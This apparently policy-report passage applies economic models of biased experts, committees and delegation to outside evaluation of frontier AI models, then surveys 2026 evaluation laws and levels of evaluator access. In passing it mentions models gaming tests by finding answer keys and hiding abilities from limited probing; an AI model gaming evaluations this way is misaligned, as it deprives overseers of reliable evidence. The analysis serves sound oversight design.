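Whether a second evaluator helps depends on which way the two lean and whether they answer separately. In a 2001 model by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, two experts both know the true state and speak in turn, with the second hearing the first. According to the summary in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010), if both lean the same way, the deciding body gains nothing by also hearing the more biased one. If they lean opposite ways, hearing both is better than hearing either alone. One round still doesn't reveal everything the experts know, but a longer debate that allows rebuttal can.

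Experts who are biased in the same direction may report honestly if they report separately. Suppose two evaluators both want stronger safeguards than the deciding body does, and they report at the same time. The deciding body can announce that it will believe the lower of the two reports. Neither evaluator can then get stronger safeguards by exaggerating alone, so both may as well be honest. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, prove that this works for biases of any size.

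This honesty is fragile, though. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that when there is only one quantity to learn, fully honest equilibria fail if there is even a tiny chance that an expert makes a mistake. Two different reports may then simply mean that one evaluator made a mistake, and the deciding body has no good reason to believe the lower one. Two evaluators who talk beforehand could also agree to exaggerate.

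Battaglini's main result concerns decisions with several dimensions. Suppose a developer must choose its safeguards against misuse and its monitoring of internal use. One evaluator always wants stronger misuse safeguards than the developer does but agrees with it about monitoring. Another agrees with the developer about misuse safeguards but not about monitoring. The developer should ask the first about monitoring and the second about misuse. Neither evaluator then gains from lying, however biased it is on the other question.

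The method still works if both evaluators are biased on both questions, as long as their biases are in different proportions. Suppose the first wants 0.3 more misuse safeguards and 0.1 more monitoring than is needed, and the second wants 0.1 more misuse safeguards and 0.3 more monitoring. The developer asks the first for the sum of the needed misuse safeguards and three times the needed monitoring, and the second for the sum of three times the needed misuse safeguards and the needed monitoring. If the true needs are 0.5 and 0.4, the honest answers are 1.7 and 1.9, and the developer can solve for both needs. With the second answer fixed, a lie by the first evaluator that raised misuse safeguards by 0.1 would lower monitoring by 0.3. Since the first evaluator cares three times as much about extra misuse safeguards as about extra monitoring, the loss cancels the gain, and any large lie leaves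 it worse off. Battaglini (2002) states that full revelation is generically possible however large the conflict of interest.

Ambrus and Takahashi found that the result depends on having no limits on the possible states. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. One adviser favours education and the other favours the military. They can send reports that would together require more than the whole budget. If their biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, no response by the policymaker deters both advisers from lying. Small biases are less of a problem. For a single quantity between 0 and 1, a fully honest equilibrium exists if the two biases add up to no more than 0.5, though Battaglini's objection about mistakes applies to it.

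AI evaluators don't meet most of these conditions. Krishna and Morgan, Battaglini, and Ambrus and Takahashi all assume that every expert knows the true state, but METR could not get a robust estimate of Sol's time horizon. Safeguards also have a lower limit, which is to have none. Nobody has measured any evaluator's bias, let alone the ratios between its biases on different risks.

The division of labour among evaluators is probably the larger obstacle. Cross-checking requires two experts who know about the same thing, but METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI studied mostly different questions about Sol. Battaglini's method would also have the developer consult each evaluator on matters where it has no leaning. But people tend to found biosecurity organisations because they worry about biological risks, so the evaluator that knows most about a risk may well have the strongest leaning on it.

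Full revelation is harder to achieve when experts are imperfectly informed, but consulting a second expert can still help. Moreno de Barreda describes a 1993 model by David Austen-Smith in which a legislature can refer a bill to one imperfectly informed committee or to two. Each committee reveals less when the legislature also consults the other, but the two together still reveal more than one would alone. This gives some reason to consult a second evaluator with a different leaning even if the two won't reveal everything they know.

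### When the deciding body has its own evidence

A deciding body that distrusts its adviser might run its own tests. Moreno de Barreda shows that this can backfire, using an example with three equally likely states: 0, ½ and 1. The expert wants an action ⅓ higher than the deciding body does. If the deciding body has no evidence of its own, it can learn from the expert whether the state is 0. An expert who sees 0 wants the action ⅓. Reporting "0" leads to the action 0, which is closer to ⅓ than the ¾ that follows from reporting "not 0", so the expert reports honestly. The deciding body's expected loss is then 0.042.

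The expert's message becomes uninformative if the deciding body also has a private test that is right 70% of the time. An expert who sees 0 knows that the test will probably point to 0 too. If the expert says "not 0" anyway, the deciding body will most likely choose ½, and otherwise 0.65. Both are closer than 0 to the expert's preferred ⅓, so the expert lies. The deciding body then has to rely on the test alone, and its expected loss rises to 0.071.

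The same thing happens in the standard case with a bias of 0.05. If the deciding body has a test with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.3, the boundaries between the ranges move from 0.133 and 0.467 to about 0.086 and 0.39, which makes the ranges more unequal and the advice cruder. The deciding body relies more on its own test when the expert's message is vague, so exaggeration is safest for the expert where the ranges are widest. When the standard deviation is below about 0.19, only two ranges remain, and below about 0.09 the expert conveys nothing. Even counting the test's own benefit, the deciding body is better off without the test unless the standard deviation is below 0.1735.

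A regulator may still benefit from building its own testing team, even if the tests are mediocre. An expert who strongly dislikes uncertainty may reveal more when it cannot predict what the deciding body will do, and Moreno de Barreda gives a case where this happens. If the expert's bias is 0.25 or more, it would have given no useful advice even without the tests, so the regulator loses none by running them.

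How much the expert can tell the deciding body also depends on the kind of error in the deciding body's own evidence. *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?* (Ishida and Shimizu, 2012) considers a deciding body with a test that is either exactly right or pure noise, and it can't tell which. When the expert's message fits the test result, the deciding body puts some weight on the result. When the two clash, it concludes that the test has failed and follows the message completely. A lie is more likely to clash with the test, and the deciding body then acts on the whole exaggeration, which moves the action further than the expert wants. The deciding body's own evidence therefore makes the expert more honest. With a bias of 0.25, the expert can convey some information, whereas a deciding body with no evidence of its own would learn nothing from the expert.

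Tests of AI models can fail in this all-or-nothing way. If a model got its score by finding the answer key, the score is almost no evidence of its ability, whereas a score based on a small sample is only imprecise. Ishida and Shimizu's version may therefore fit some capability tests better, but they agree that most earlier work reaches the opposite conclusion.

Garfagnini and colleagues also find that, when there are only two options, the deciding body follows the expert's recommendation only if its own evidence is in a middle range. If that evidence is very favorable or very unfavorable, the body acts on it regardless of what the expert recommends.

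### When everyone knows the expert's bias

Rules that make experts disclose their interests are popular. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's *Clearly Biased Experts* (2008) lists US laws that impose them on investment advisers, lobbyists and political advertisers. The rules are meant to let listeners correct for an expert's bias, but an expert who expects the correction exaggerates more. The paper cites two earlier papers in which disclosure can hurt communication when the size of the bias is uncertain, and a third, by Li and Madarász, in which disclosure always hurts communication when the direction of the bias is uncertain.

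Disclosing which way an evaluator leans can make its advice much less useful. Suppose that, in the standard set-up, the bias is 0.25 and the deciding body thinks the evaluator is equally likely to want stronger or weaker safeguards. The evaluator says "high" or "low". The deciding body cannot correct for a bias whose direction it doesn't know, so it responds to "high" with 0.6875 and to "low" with 0.3125, which are equally far from 0.5. An evaluator that wants stronger safeguards therefore says "high" whenever the state is above 0.25, and one that wants weaker safeguards says it only above 0.75. The message is still informative, and the expected loss is 0.048. If the evaluator discloses which way it leans, no advice is credible at a bias of 0.25, and the expected loss rises to 0.083.

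This result depends on the deciding body being unsure which way the evaluator leans. If everyone already assumes that an evaluator leans towards caution, or towards the developer that pays it, formally disclosing that lean reveals little. Disclosure can also serve purposes that the model leaves out, such as letting the deciding body choose a different evaluator.

Knowing the expert's motives can help when there are several things to report on. Chakraborty and Harbaugh assume that the expert's preferences are common knowledge and don't depend on the facts, as with a seller who always wants a higher price. They prove that some credible advice is always possible if there are at least two dimensions. Suppose an evaluator wants as much alarm as possible about both cyber risk and biological risk, and cares equally about each. If each risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the deciding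 body can't trust the evaluator's claims about how high either one is. But the evaluator can credibly say which is higher. "Cyber is worse" leads the deciding body to estimate ⅔ for cyber and ⅓ for biology, and "biology is worse" does the reverse. Total alarm is the same either way, so the evaluator gains nothing by lying. If the evaluator cares four times as much about cyber risk, the deciding body has to know that to adjust the comparison, so disclosing it helps.

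This suggests that readers of evaluation reports can trust an evaluator's ranking of risks more than its estimate of how large each risk is. Even when an organisation's overall verdict is predictable, its claim that a model is more dangerous in one area than in another can be believable.

### When lies are costly or claims can be checked

Experts usually have some reason not to lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) models this as a penalty that grows with the size of the lie, whether because an audit might expose it, because fabricating evidence takes work, or because people dislike lying. Almost every expert in the model still overstates the truth, and the deciding body expects this and discounts what they claim. The discount applies even to an honest evaluator. If the deciding body expects every evaluator to add 0.1, one that truthfully reports 0.4 will leave it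 believing 0.3.

The deciding body can still work out the truth when the state is low, because each low state leads to a different claim. Near the top of the scale there is no room left to exaggerate, so experts with different findings all make the highest claims. When experts have more to lose by lying, fewer of them do this and reports approach the plain truth, but when they have less to lose, more of them do it and claims become extremely inflated. Kartik's example is a stockbroker's analyst, who tends to recommend a share too favourably when the firm also underwrites it.

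Experiments give the theory partial support. Kartik cites laboratory studies in which people revealed more than cheap-talk models predict. In Chung and Harbaugh's *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, experts recommended one of two options that both benefited them, and the listener could decline both. Behaviour largely matched the theory.

In *Efficient communication in organizations*, Vaccari (2026) asks how best to consult experts on a yes-or-no decision when they can lie, but only with effort. A single expert always wastes effort on persuasion. Questioning several experts privately works unless they collude. The only simple arrangement that gets the truth without wasted effort and withstands collusion is to have two experts with opposed interests report publicly, one after the other, with the first report setting the burden of proof for the second.

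Suppose that holding a model back is right when the state is above zero, and that each expert gains 1 from getting its way and loses an amount equal to the distance between its report and the truth. The first expert wants to hold and reports 0.2. The deciding body will release only if the second expert, who wants release, reports −0.8 or lower. If the state is 0.2, the second expert would lose at least as much from that report as it would gain from winning, so it has no reason to lie. If the state is −0.1, it would lose only 0.7 by reporting −0.8, so it makes that report and wins. The first expert can foresee that a false report of 0.2 would fail, so it doesn't lie.

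Vaccari requires the two experts to be "opposed" only in the mild sense that they prefer different decisions when the deciding body itself is indifferent. A regulator that hears first from a developer, through its published safety argument, and then from a somewhat cautious outside reviewer would fit. METR's public review of Anthropic's risk report followed roughly that order. But Vaccari also assumes that the second expert knows everything the first does, which is rarely true of an outside reviewer.

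If the deciding body can check claims completely, an expert can withhold information but cannot lie. *Verifiability and effective persuasion* (2023) describes the "unravelling argument" for this case. Suppose an expert wants its audience to think a model is as safe as possible, and its evidence of safety could score anywhere from 0 to 1. If only experts with scores above 0.5 published them, the audience would assume that those who stayed silent had an average score of 0.25. An expert with 0.4 would then publish too, which would lower the audience's estimate for the remaining silent experts, and the process would continue until only the worst score stayed hidden.

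The argument works only if the audience knows that the expert has a result. If there is an even chance that the expert never ran the test, silence is weaker evidence of a bad result, and an expert can safely hide any score below about 0.41. Outsiders often face this uncertainty because they don't know which tests an AI evaluator has run.

Some of an evaluator's claims are much easier to check than others. A developer can run a universal jailbreak and see whether it works, so an evaluator that leans towards caution cannot invent one. A report that a team looked for a jailbreak and found none is much harder to confirm, because the developer would have to know how hard the team tried. An evaluator that leans towards release could search half-heartedly and truthfully report that it found nothing. Publishing the planned tests and the hours set aside for them before the work starts would make a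 weak search easier to notice.

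## Should the evaluator's verdict bind the deciding body?

Advice loses much of its content because the expert knows the deciding body will use it however it likes. The deciding body could give up some of that freedom before asking for advice. In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) used this idea to explain why the US House of Representatives refers bills to small specialist committees, then often limits or forbids amendments to what they send back. The majority accepts these limits even though it could refuse them.

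### A legislature that ties its own hands

The model has two players, a committee and the full chamber, which Gilligan and Krehbiel call the floor. One of their examples is farm policy. Nobody knows at first how much farmers will earn from other sources, so nobody knows how large a subsidy they need. Suppose the right subsidy, by the floor's own standards, could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The committee is friendlier to farmers and always wants 0.05 more. Each side loses the squared distance between the subsidy that passes and the one it wants, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. The game has four steps:

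1. The floor commits to a rule. Under an open rule, it may pass any subsidy it likes, whatever the committee proposes. Under a closed rule, it may only accept the committee's bill or keep the status quo, here a subsidy of 0.5.
2. The committee decides whether to pay a cost to learn what the right subsidy is. The floor sees whether the committee has studied the question, but not what it found.
3. The committee proposes a bill.
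4. The floor infers what it can from the bill, and votes.

Under the open rule, the committee's bill is cheap talk. With a bias of 0.05, as in the earlier example, the floor's expected loss is 0.0833 if the committee learns nothing and 0.0159 if the committee is informed. Studying reduces the committee's own loss by the same amount, about 0.067, because the floor still sets the subsidy at the level the floor expects to be right. But the committee bears the whole cost of studying, so it studies only if that cost is below 0.067, although studying would benefit the two sides together at any cost up to 0.135.

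Under the closed rule, the committee has a reason to be precise. If the right subsidy is 0.2, it proposes 0.25, which is exactly what it wants. The floor can infer that the right figure is 0.2, but it can't amend the bill. It votes yes because 0.25 is much better for it than the status quo of 0.5. The same happens whenever the right subsidy is below 0.45 or above 0.65. The bills become vague when the right subsidy is closer to the status quo. If it is between 0.55 and 0.65, the committee always proposes 0.7, which the floor is only just willing to accept. The status quo stands if the right subsidy is between 0.45 and 0.55.

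When the committee has studied, the floor's expected loss under the closed rule is 0.0032, a fifth of its loss under the open rule. Most of this (0.0025) comes from subsidies that are on average 0.05 too high, and the rest from what the floor still doesn't know. The committee gains more from studying than under the open rule, because it now gets its preferred subsidy on average, so it will study at any cost up to 0.085. If studying costs 0.075, the committee studies only under the closed rule, and the floor loses 0.0032 instead of the 0.0833 it would lose under the open rule.

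Giving up the right to amend benefits the floor only if the committee's aims are fairly close to its own. In this example, if the committee's bias is below about 0.157, the closed rule is at least as good for the floor whatever the cost of study. For somewhat larger biases, the closed rule is better only if the committee would not study without it. With a very biased committee, the floor should keep its right to amend.

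Besides restricting amendments, the floor can make study easier for a committee or appoint one whose views are closer to its own. Gilligan and Krehbiel describe how the House did all three in the 1970s, and a national energy law passed after several sessions had ended without one. The House set up a special energy committee with extra staff and a more moderate membership than many of the committees that had fought over the subject, and it allowed only that committee to offer amendments on the floor.

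### Why legislatures restrict amendments

The energy law fits the informational theory, but political scientists have other explanations for powerful committees. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) summarises the main ones. On the distributive account, committees let legislators trade favours. A member from a farming state gets a seat on the agriculture committee, and the seat's power makes other members' promises to that state credible. On the partisan account, majority-party leaders use committees to control the agenda and reward loyal members. Another theory is that committees make it harder for outsiders to buy a law with bribes or campaign contributions.

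The history of restrictive rules in the House could support either the informational or the partisan account. These rules became common from the 1870s, when the chamber's workload was growing fast. Members introduced 37,409 bills between 1871 and 1881 and 81,060 between 1891 and 1901. Gilligan and Krehbiel argue that a chamber facing so many new and technical subjects needed informed committees more. They also acknowledge that the party system changed in the same decades and that strong parties make restrictive rules easier to impose.

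Later evidence from Congress is more favourable to the partisan account. Marshall (1999) studied four Congresses from the 1980s and 1990s and concluded that the choice of restrictive rules mostly reflected the majority party's policy aims, not a need for information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Legislative Procedures and House Committee Organization*, important bills almost always reach the House floor under special terms set by the Rules Committee, which the Service calls the "arm of the leadership". Diermeier, Prato and Vlaicu (2012) offer another reason for a majority to accept such terms. Open bargaining is unpredictable, and a majority that dislikes risk may prefer a biased procedure whose outcome it can foresee.

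Gilligan and Krehbiel assume that the floor commits to a rule before the committee starts work, but the House votes on the rule after the committee has reported its bill. They reply that precedents, party leaders and the Rules Committee make the floor's informal promises fairly reliable. In Banks's model (*Committee proposals and restrictive rules*, 1999), the floor chooses the rule only after seeing the bill. When policy has more than one dimension, the floor almost always chooses the closed rule, but the result can be almost identical to the one under an open rule, because a committee that foresees the vote can write a bill that the floor has little wish to amend. Frequent closed rules are therefore weak evidence that a legislature has given up any power.

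Battaglini and colleagues tested the theory in the laboratory, where they could see what the experts knew. Two players, the experts, learned a number and sent messages to a third, who played the legislature. One expert wanted a higher action than the legislature did, and the other wanted a lower one. Under the open rule, the legislature could choose any action. Under the closed rule, it could only accept the first expert's proposal or keep the status quo, and the second expert could only comment.

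The experts' messages improved decisions under both rules, and more biased experts helped less, as expected from the theory. But the legislature did better under the open rule. The closed rule shifted outcomes towards the expert who made the proposal, with no observed gain in information to offset the shift. However, the experts were given their information, so the experiment did not test whether a closed rule makes experts work harder to get it, which was half of the original argument.

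A second expert didn't significantly help the legislature under the open rule either. Players tended to follow a single recommendation but often ignored both when two conflicted. A deciding body that commissions two evaluators should probably decide beforehand what it'll do if they disagree.

### Handing over the decision

A deciding body can go further than a closed rule and let the expert decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares such delegation with asking for advice. An expert that decides for itself has no reason to be vague, so its decision uses everything it knows. But the action is always off by the expert's bias, b, so the deciding body's loss is b². With a bias of 0.05, the loss is 0.0025, less than a sixth of the loss under cheap talk.

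| Bias | Open rule (cheap talk) | Closed rule, Gilligan and Krehbiel's version | Closed rule, most informative version | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0032 | 0.0027 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0153 | 0.0113 | 0.0100 |
| 0.15 | 0.0433 | 0.0405 | 0.0270 | 0.0225 |

Delegation remains the best choice until its loss, b², exceeds 1/12, the loss from deciding without any advice. This happens at a bias of about 0.289. Cheap talk stops conveying information at a bias of 0.25, so in this standard case delegation is better than advice whenever the advice is informative. Dessein's general rule is that the deciding body should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large compared with its own uncertainty.

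Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually hurts the deciding body. The closed rule is such a veto, and the table shows why it does slightly worse than delegation. The expert knows that the deciding body will reject some proposals in favour of the status quo, so the expert becomes vague about cases close to the status quo. *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation* (Lubensky and Schmidbauer, 2016) works out every equilibrium under a closed rule and confirms that even the most informative one is worse for the deciding body than delegation.

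This ranking depends on the status quo and on what the deciding body expects. Lubensky and Schmidbauer show that a veto is better than delegation if the right action is very likely to be at or just below the status quo, because the veto then keeps the expert from overshooting. If the status quo can be chosen, the best one for a bias of 0.05 is 0.95, near the top of the scale. The expert still gets 0.05 more than is needed in most cases, but it can't push the action above 0.95, and the deciding body's loss falls to 0.0023. By the same reasoning, the deciding body could let an evaluator that leans towards caution set safeguards up to a fixed maximum.

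Other changes to the model can make advice better than delegation. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister hears from a junior official through a senior one biased in the opposite direction. The senior official garbles the message in a way that makes honesty safer for the junior official. For some levels of bias, the minister does better with this advice than by delegating.

*A Numerical Analysis of Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Squintani and Severinov, 2011) poses a more serious challenge. The expert in this paper starts out uninformed and pays for each test. In their calculations, the deciding body should ask for advice if the expert's bias is low, do its own research if the bias is high, and delegate only in a fairly small range in between. Asking for advice works well because the deciding body can threaten to ignore any report based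 on too few tests. This threat makes the expert run more tests than it otherwise would, sometimes more than the deciding body would have run for itself.

Gilligan and Krehbiel reach nearly the opposite conclusion about effort, since their committee works harder when the full legislature gives up power. The results differ partly because Gilligan and Krehbiel's committee learns either everything or nothing, whereas Argenziano and colleagues' expert chooses how thorough to be. Testing an AI model is much more like the second case. A regulator or a large customer could refuse to credit any evaluation with less than a stated amount of testing, and this might get better work from evaluators than a promise to follow their verdicts. The regulator or customer would need to see how much testing was done, though, and Argenziano and colleagues find that the deciding body is worse off when it can't observe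 the expert's effort.

These comparisons are about actions on a scale, such as how strict the safeguards should be. If the deciding body can only release the model or hold it back, and has no evidence of its own, it gains much less from delegating. In the earlier example in which release gained 7 or lost 3, the deciding body gets the same payoff whether it follows the evaluator whose cutoff is a 50% chance of hazard or lets that evaluator decide. If it let the evaluator whose cutoff is 30% decide, it would be worse off than with no evaluator. A deciding body that cares only about its own payoff would choose to follow any verdict that benefits it, so it gains from being bound only if that gets the evaluator to work harder.

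### Formal and real authority

A party with the legal right to decide may have little influence on what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In their model, a boss and a subordinate investigate a set of possible projects, and each is more likely to find out what the projects are worth if they put in more effort. The boss picks their own favourite if they find out. Otherwise, they approve whatever the subordinate recommends, since choosing blindly could be disastrous. In that case, the subordinate has real authority without any formal authority.

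Suppose the boss's favourite project is worth 1 to the boss and the subordinate's favourite is worth 0.7 to the boss on average. The boss has a 40% chance of finding out the facts and the subordinate has a 50% chance. If the boss has formal authority, the boss can expect 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.61, before subtracting the effort of investigating. But the subordinate has less reason to investigate, knowing that the boss will overrule or bypass them 40% of the time.

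If the boss delegates the decision, the subordinate's findings always count, so the subordinate will look harder. If it still learns nothing, it can follow the boss's recommendation. If the boss's own chance of finding out stays at 40%, the boss benefits from delegating only if doing so raises the subordinate's chance above 70%.

Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority to subordinates even when the boss keeps the formal right to decide. For example, a boss who has too many subordinates or must decide urgently has little time to check their work. Another of their examples is a thesis examiner from outside the university who first sees the thesis when it is finished and usually has to accept it. An outside evaluator that first sees a model shortly before launch is in a similar position.

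In this model's terms, a law that let an evaluator block an AI release would give the evaluator formal authority. But the developer would still know far more about the AI system, and an evaluator with little time and few staff might approve almost everything the developer proposed, unless it routinely refused when unsure. Real authority would then stay with the developer, and the public might trust the approval more than it deserved.

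Formal authority can also reduce communication. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate may tell a boss less when their aims are far apart, for fear that the boss will use the information against the subordinate. A developer that now shares raw reasoning traces and incident reports with a friendly adviser might share only what the law required if that adviser could stop its launch. This is a drawback of a binding verdict, although a legal duty to disclose could partly offset it.

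A developer could voluntarily promise to obey its evaluators, but such a promise is hard to make credible. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss can at best delegate decisions informally within an organisation, because the boss can always overturn them. A company that publicly promised to follow an evaluator's verdict would lose some reputation by breaking its word, but whether the prospect of that loss deterred it would depend on how much was at stake in the launch.

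### Four degrees of force

An AI evaluator's verdict could have one of four degrees of force. It could be advice that the developer may ignore, or advice that the developer must answer in public. The evaluator could also have a veto, which lets a release go ahead unless the evaluator objects, or the developer could need a licence, which requires the evaluator's approval before any release.

Developers are currently free to ignore the evaluator's advice. In the release example, a developer that bears only 20 of the 100 in harm ignores it, so the review benefits no one.

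A duty to answer in public could change this, even if it added only a little pressure. Releasing a flagged model is worth only about 1.1 to this developer on average, because the likely gain is not much larger than its share of the likely harm. If the lost customers or political trouble from defending the release in public would outweigh that benefit, the developer holds the model back. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar when it recorded which outside recommendations on gpt-oss it had rejected and why. Kalkar and colleagues propose a more formal version. The company would have a set period to correct the problem or dispute the finding, and would document its reasons. The evaluator would retest any correction, a separate panel of experts would review technical disputes, and any unresolved issues would stay visible in the assessment record.

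The duty to explain publicly has little effect on a developer that expects nobody to care, or one for which the launch is worth much more. If the release were worth ten times as much and the harm were ten times as great, the developer would lose about 11 by holding back, and an awkward public explanation might hurt it less than that.

A veto works whatever the developer's incentives are. If the evaluator blocks every flagged model, society gains 3.05 and the developer loses 0.15. The developer therefore wouldn't volunteer for a veto, even though its loss is far smaller than society's gain. This is the strongest argument for binding verdicts, and it is missing from the models of committees and delegation, which include only the deciding body's losses. A legislature's floor represents a majority of elected members, whereas a developer's board represents its shareholders and perhaps a stated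 mission.

But a veto lets the evaluator decide according to its own preferences. Even a model that passes this test has a 1.2% chance of being hazardous, so an evaluator that refused to accept any chance above 1% would block every model. Society's payoff would then be 0, compared with 4.5 from releasing without review. Advice from such an evaluator would do much less damage, since the developer could ignore it.

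A veto and a licence lead to different decisions when the evidence is inconclusive, as METR's time-horizon measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol were. After an inconclusive test, the deciding body can deploy the model if the evaluator has a veto and must make a case to use it, but not if deployment requires the evaluator's licence. If the chance of hazard was 5% before the test, deploying is the right decision, and a licence would forgo an expected gain of 4.5 each time. If the chance was 20%, holding the model back is right, as the licence requires.

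The choice between a veto and a licence also affects how the developer behaves. A developer facing a veto benefits from inconclusive tests, so it has little reason to help the evaluator, whereas one that needs a licence has to supply enough evidence to get it. A licence therefore works better when models are probably dangerous or developers are slow to share evidence, and a veto works better when most models are safe and the evaluator already has good access.

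#### Where the comparison with committees fails

In Congress, the committee is the expert and also writes the bill. In AI, the developer writes the proposal, which covers the model, its safeguards and a release plan. A regulator that could only approve or refuse that proposal would be working under a closed rule, with the developer in the committee's place. Under Gilligan and Krehbiel's argument, the developer would then study its own model more carefully if the regulator promised not to rewrite the proposal. This holds only if the developer's aims are close to the regulator's. In the release example, the developer's aims differ considerably from the public's, since the developer wants to release at any chance of hazard below one third, while the public would stop at one eleventh.

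An outside evaluator's position is weaker than a committee's. The House appoints its committees, and a committee can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. A developer usually chooses its evaluator and holds the evidence the evaluator needs. Making the verdict binding would give the developer a stronger motive to pick an evaluator that agrees with it and to be selective about what it shows. If the developer chose the evaluator and controlled its evidence, a binding verdict could easily be worse for the public than independent advice, because it would appear to constrain the developer while doing little to constrain it.

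The models also assume that an expert who does the work learns the truth, and that the deciding body can see whether the work was done. Neither assumption is safe here. A developer may be able to tell how hard its evaluator worked, since it can see the evaluator's use of the AI model, but the public can't. Until evaluators have better tests, this weakens the case for giving them a full veto. Requiring the developer to answer findings in public works better when the evidence is poor, because a developer with a good reply to a mistaken finding can give that reply and still deploy.

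### What current rules require

Almost none of the new US rules give the evaluator a veto. Kalkar and colleagues list the state and federal measures as they stood in October 2026. Many refer to "independent verification organisations", expert bodies, usually licensed or otherwise officially recognised, that would assess AI systems against set criteria.

| Measure | Status | Must AI developers undergo outside review? |
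|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | No, but AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Yes, very large frontier developers, every six months |

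Illinois has the only law in this group that requires outside review. Its auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer, and they examine catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues describe a duty to undergo the audit but mention no duty to pass it before deploying a model. A yearly audit would also be a poor way to control individual releases, since a developer may launch several models between audits. A bad audit result would probably matter through its effects on regulators, courts and customers, so the audit is closer to advice than to a veto.

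The two California laws regulate the reviewers. SB 813 lets an organisation apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for official designation by showing its expertise, independence and documented methods. Anyone who wants to act as a verification organisation needs the designation by 2028, but no developer, deployer or operator has to hire one, so a developer that expects a bad verdict can choose not to seek one. AB 1405's register may help customers find an auditor and complain about a bad one, but it attaches no consequence to the auditor's findings. HB 628, a bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025, would similarly create a voluntary licence, which the state could revoke if the evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

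Connecticut's pilot programme rewards companies that get a good verdict. The state can choose up to five verification organisations to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards, and companies that pass can get what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases. The value of this support depends on how likely a company is to be sued and how much weight a court gives the evidence. Companies that expect both to pass and to be sued have the most to gain. A company with a dangerous product can stay out and be no worse off than before, unless courts or customers start to treat its absence as a bad sign.

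The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter promise to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A bad finding could have consequences through the EU's AI Act, which allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and to fine it for refusing, but the evaluator's finding would only be evidence for the Commission's decision.

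The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill, would come closest to a national system of compulsory review. Verification organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce would check that the largest developers were reducing catastrophic risks. The licence is for the evaluator and doesn't authorise deployment. A discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license the evaluators and would protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This protection would make it safer for an evaluator to deliver an unwelcome verdict or a careless one. It matters more when the verdict has more legal force, because a developer has more reason to sue over a lost launch than over unwelcome advice.

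Anthropic's draft bill, which the company circulated in Congress, specifies the consequences of a bad verdict but sets a very high bar for them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model. The event would have to be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the government would also have to prove the risk in court before it could block a model.

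Much would depend on what "imminent" means. If a court took it to mean that the harm was more likely than not, the test in the release example could never meet the standard, because even a flagged model has only a 29.6% chance of being hazardous, although the public would want to hold it back. Such a standard could still stop a release when an evaluator had direct evidence of a grave danger, such as a model that had given testers a working design for a weapon. It would do little about risks that evaluators can estimate only roughly, which are most of the risks they now study.

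## What can an evaluator find out when the developer controls access?

Evaluators can estimate many risks only roughly, partly because the developer controls their access. The developer chooses which version of the model they examine, which tools and documents they can use, how long they have and sometimes which test they run.

### What each kind of access adds

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model by depth. With black-box access, the evaluator can send queries and read the answers. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see some of the model's internal workings and retrain the model on their own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can see and change everything inside the model.

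An evaluator can show that a model has a dangerous ability by querying it, since one working demonstration is enough. Showing that the model lacks the ability is much harder, because the evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and a failed attempt may mean that the model couldn't do the task, that it refused, or that the prompt was poor. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator that asks 100 times will miss it about 90% of the time.

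Two kinds of additional access help an evaluator explain why a model failed a task. The model's raw chain of thought may reveal that it understood the task but declined to do it. A "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed. An evaluator that can test only the commercial product has neither, and usage limits may stop it from running enough trials.

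Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. An evaluator can use them to calculate the chance of a particular answer that appears about once in 1,000 responses, without sampling until it appears. Fine-tuning (further training on examples the evaluator supplies) can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. This matters most when customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves.

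With white-box access, an evaluator can look for internal activity that accompanies lying, or alter the model's internal states to see whether hidden behaviour appears. Charnock and colleagues report that these methods have been the most useful for finding harmful behaviour in open models. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried them on closed models, so their value for the leading commercial models was still partly uncertain.

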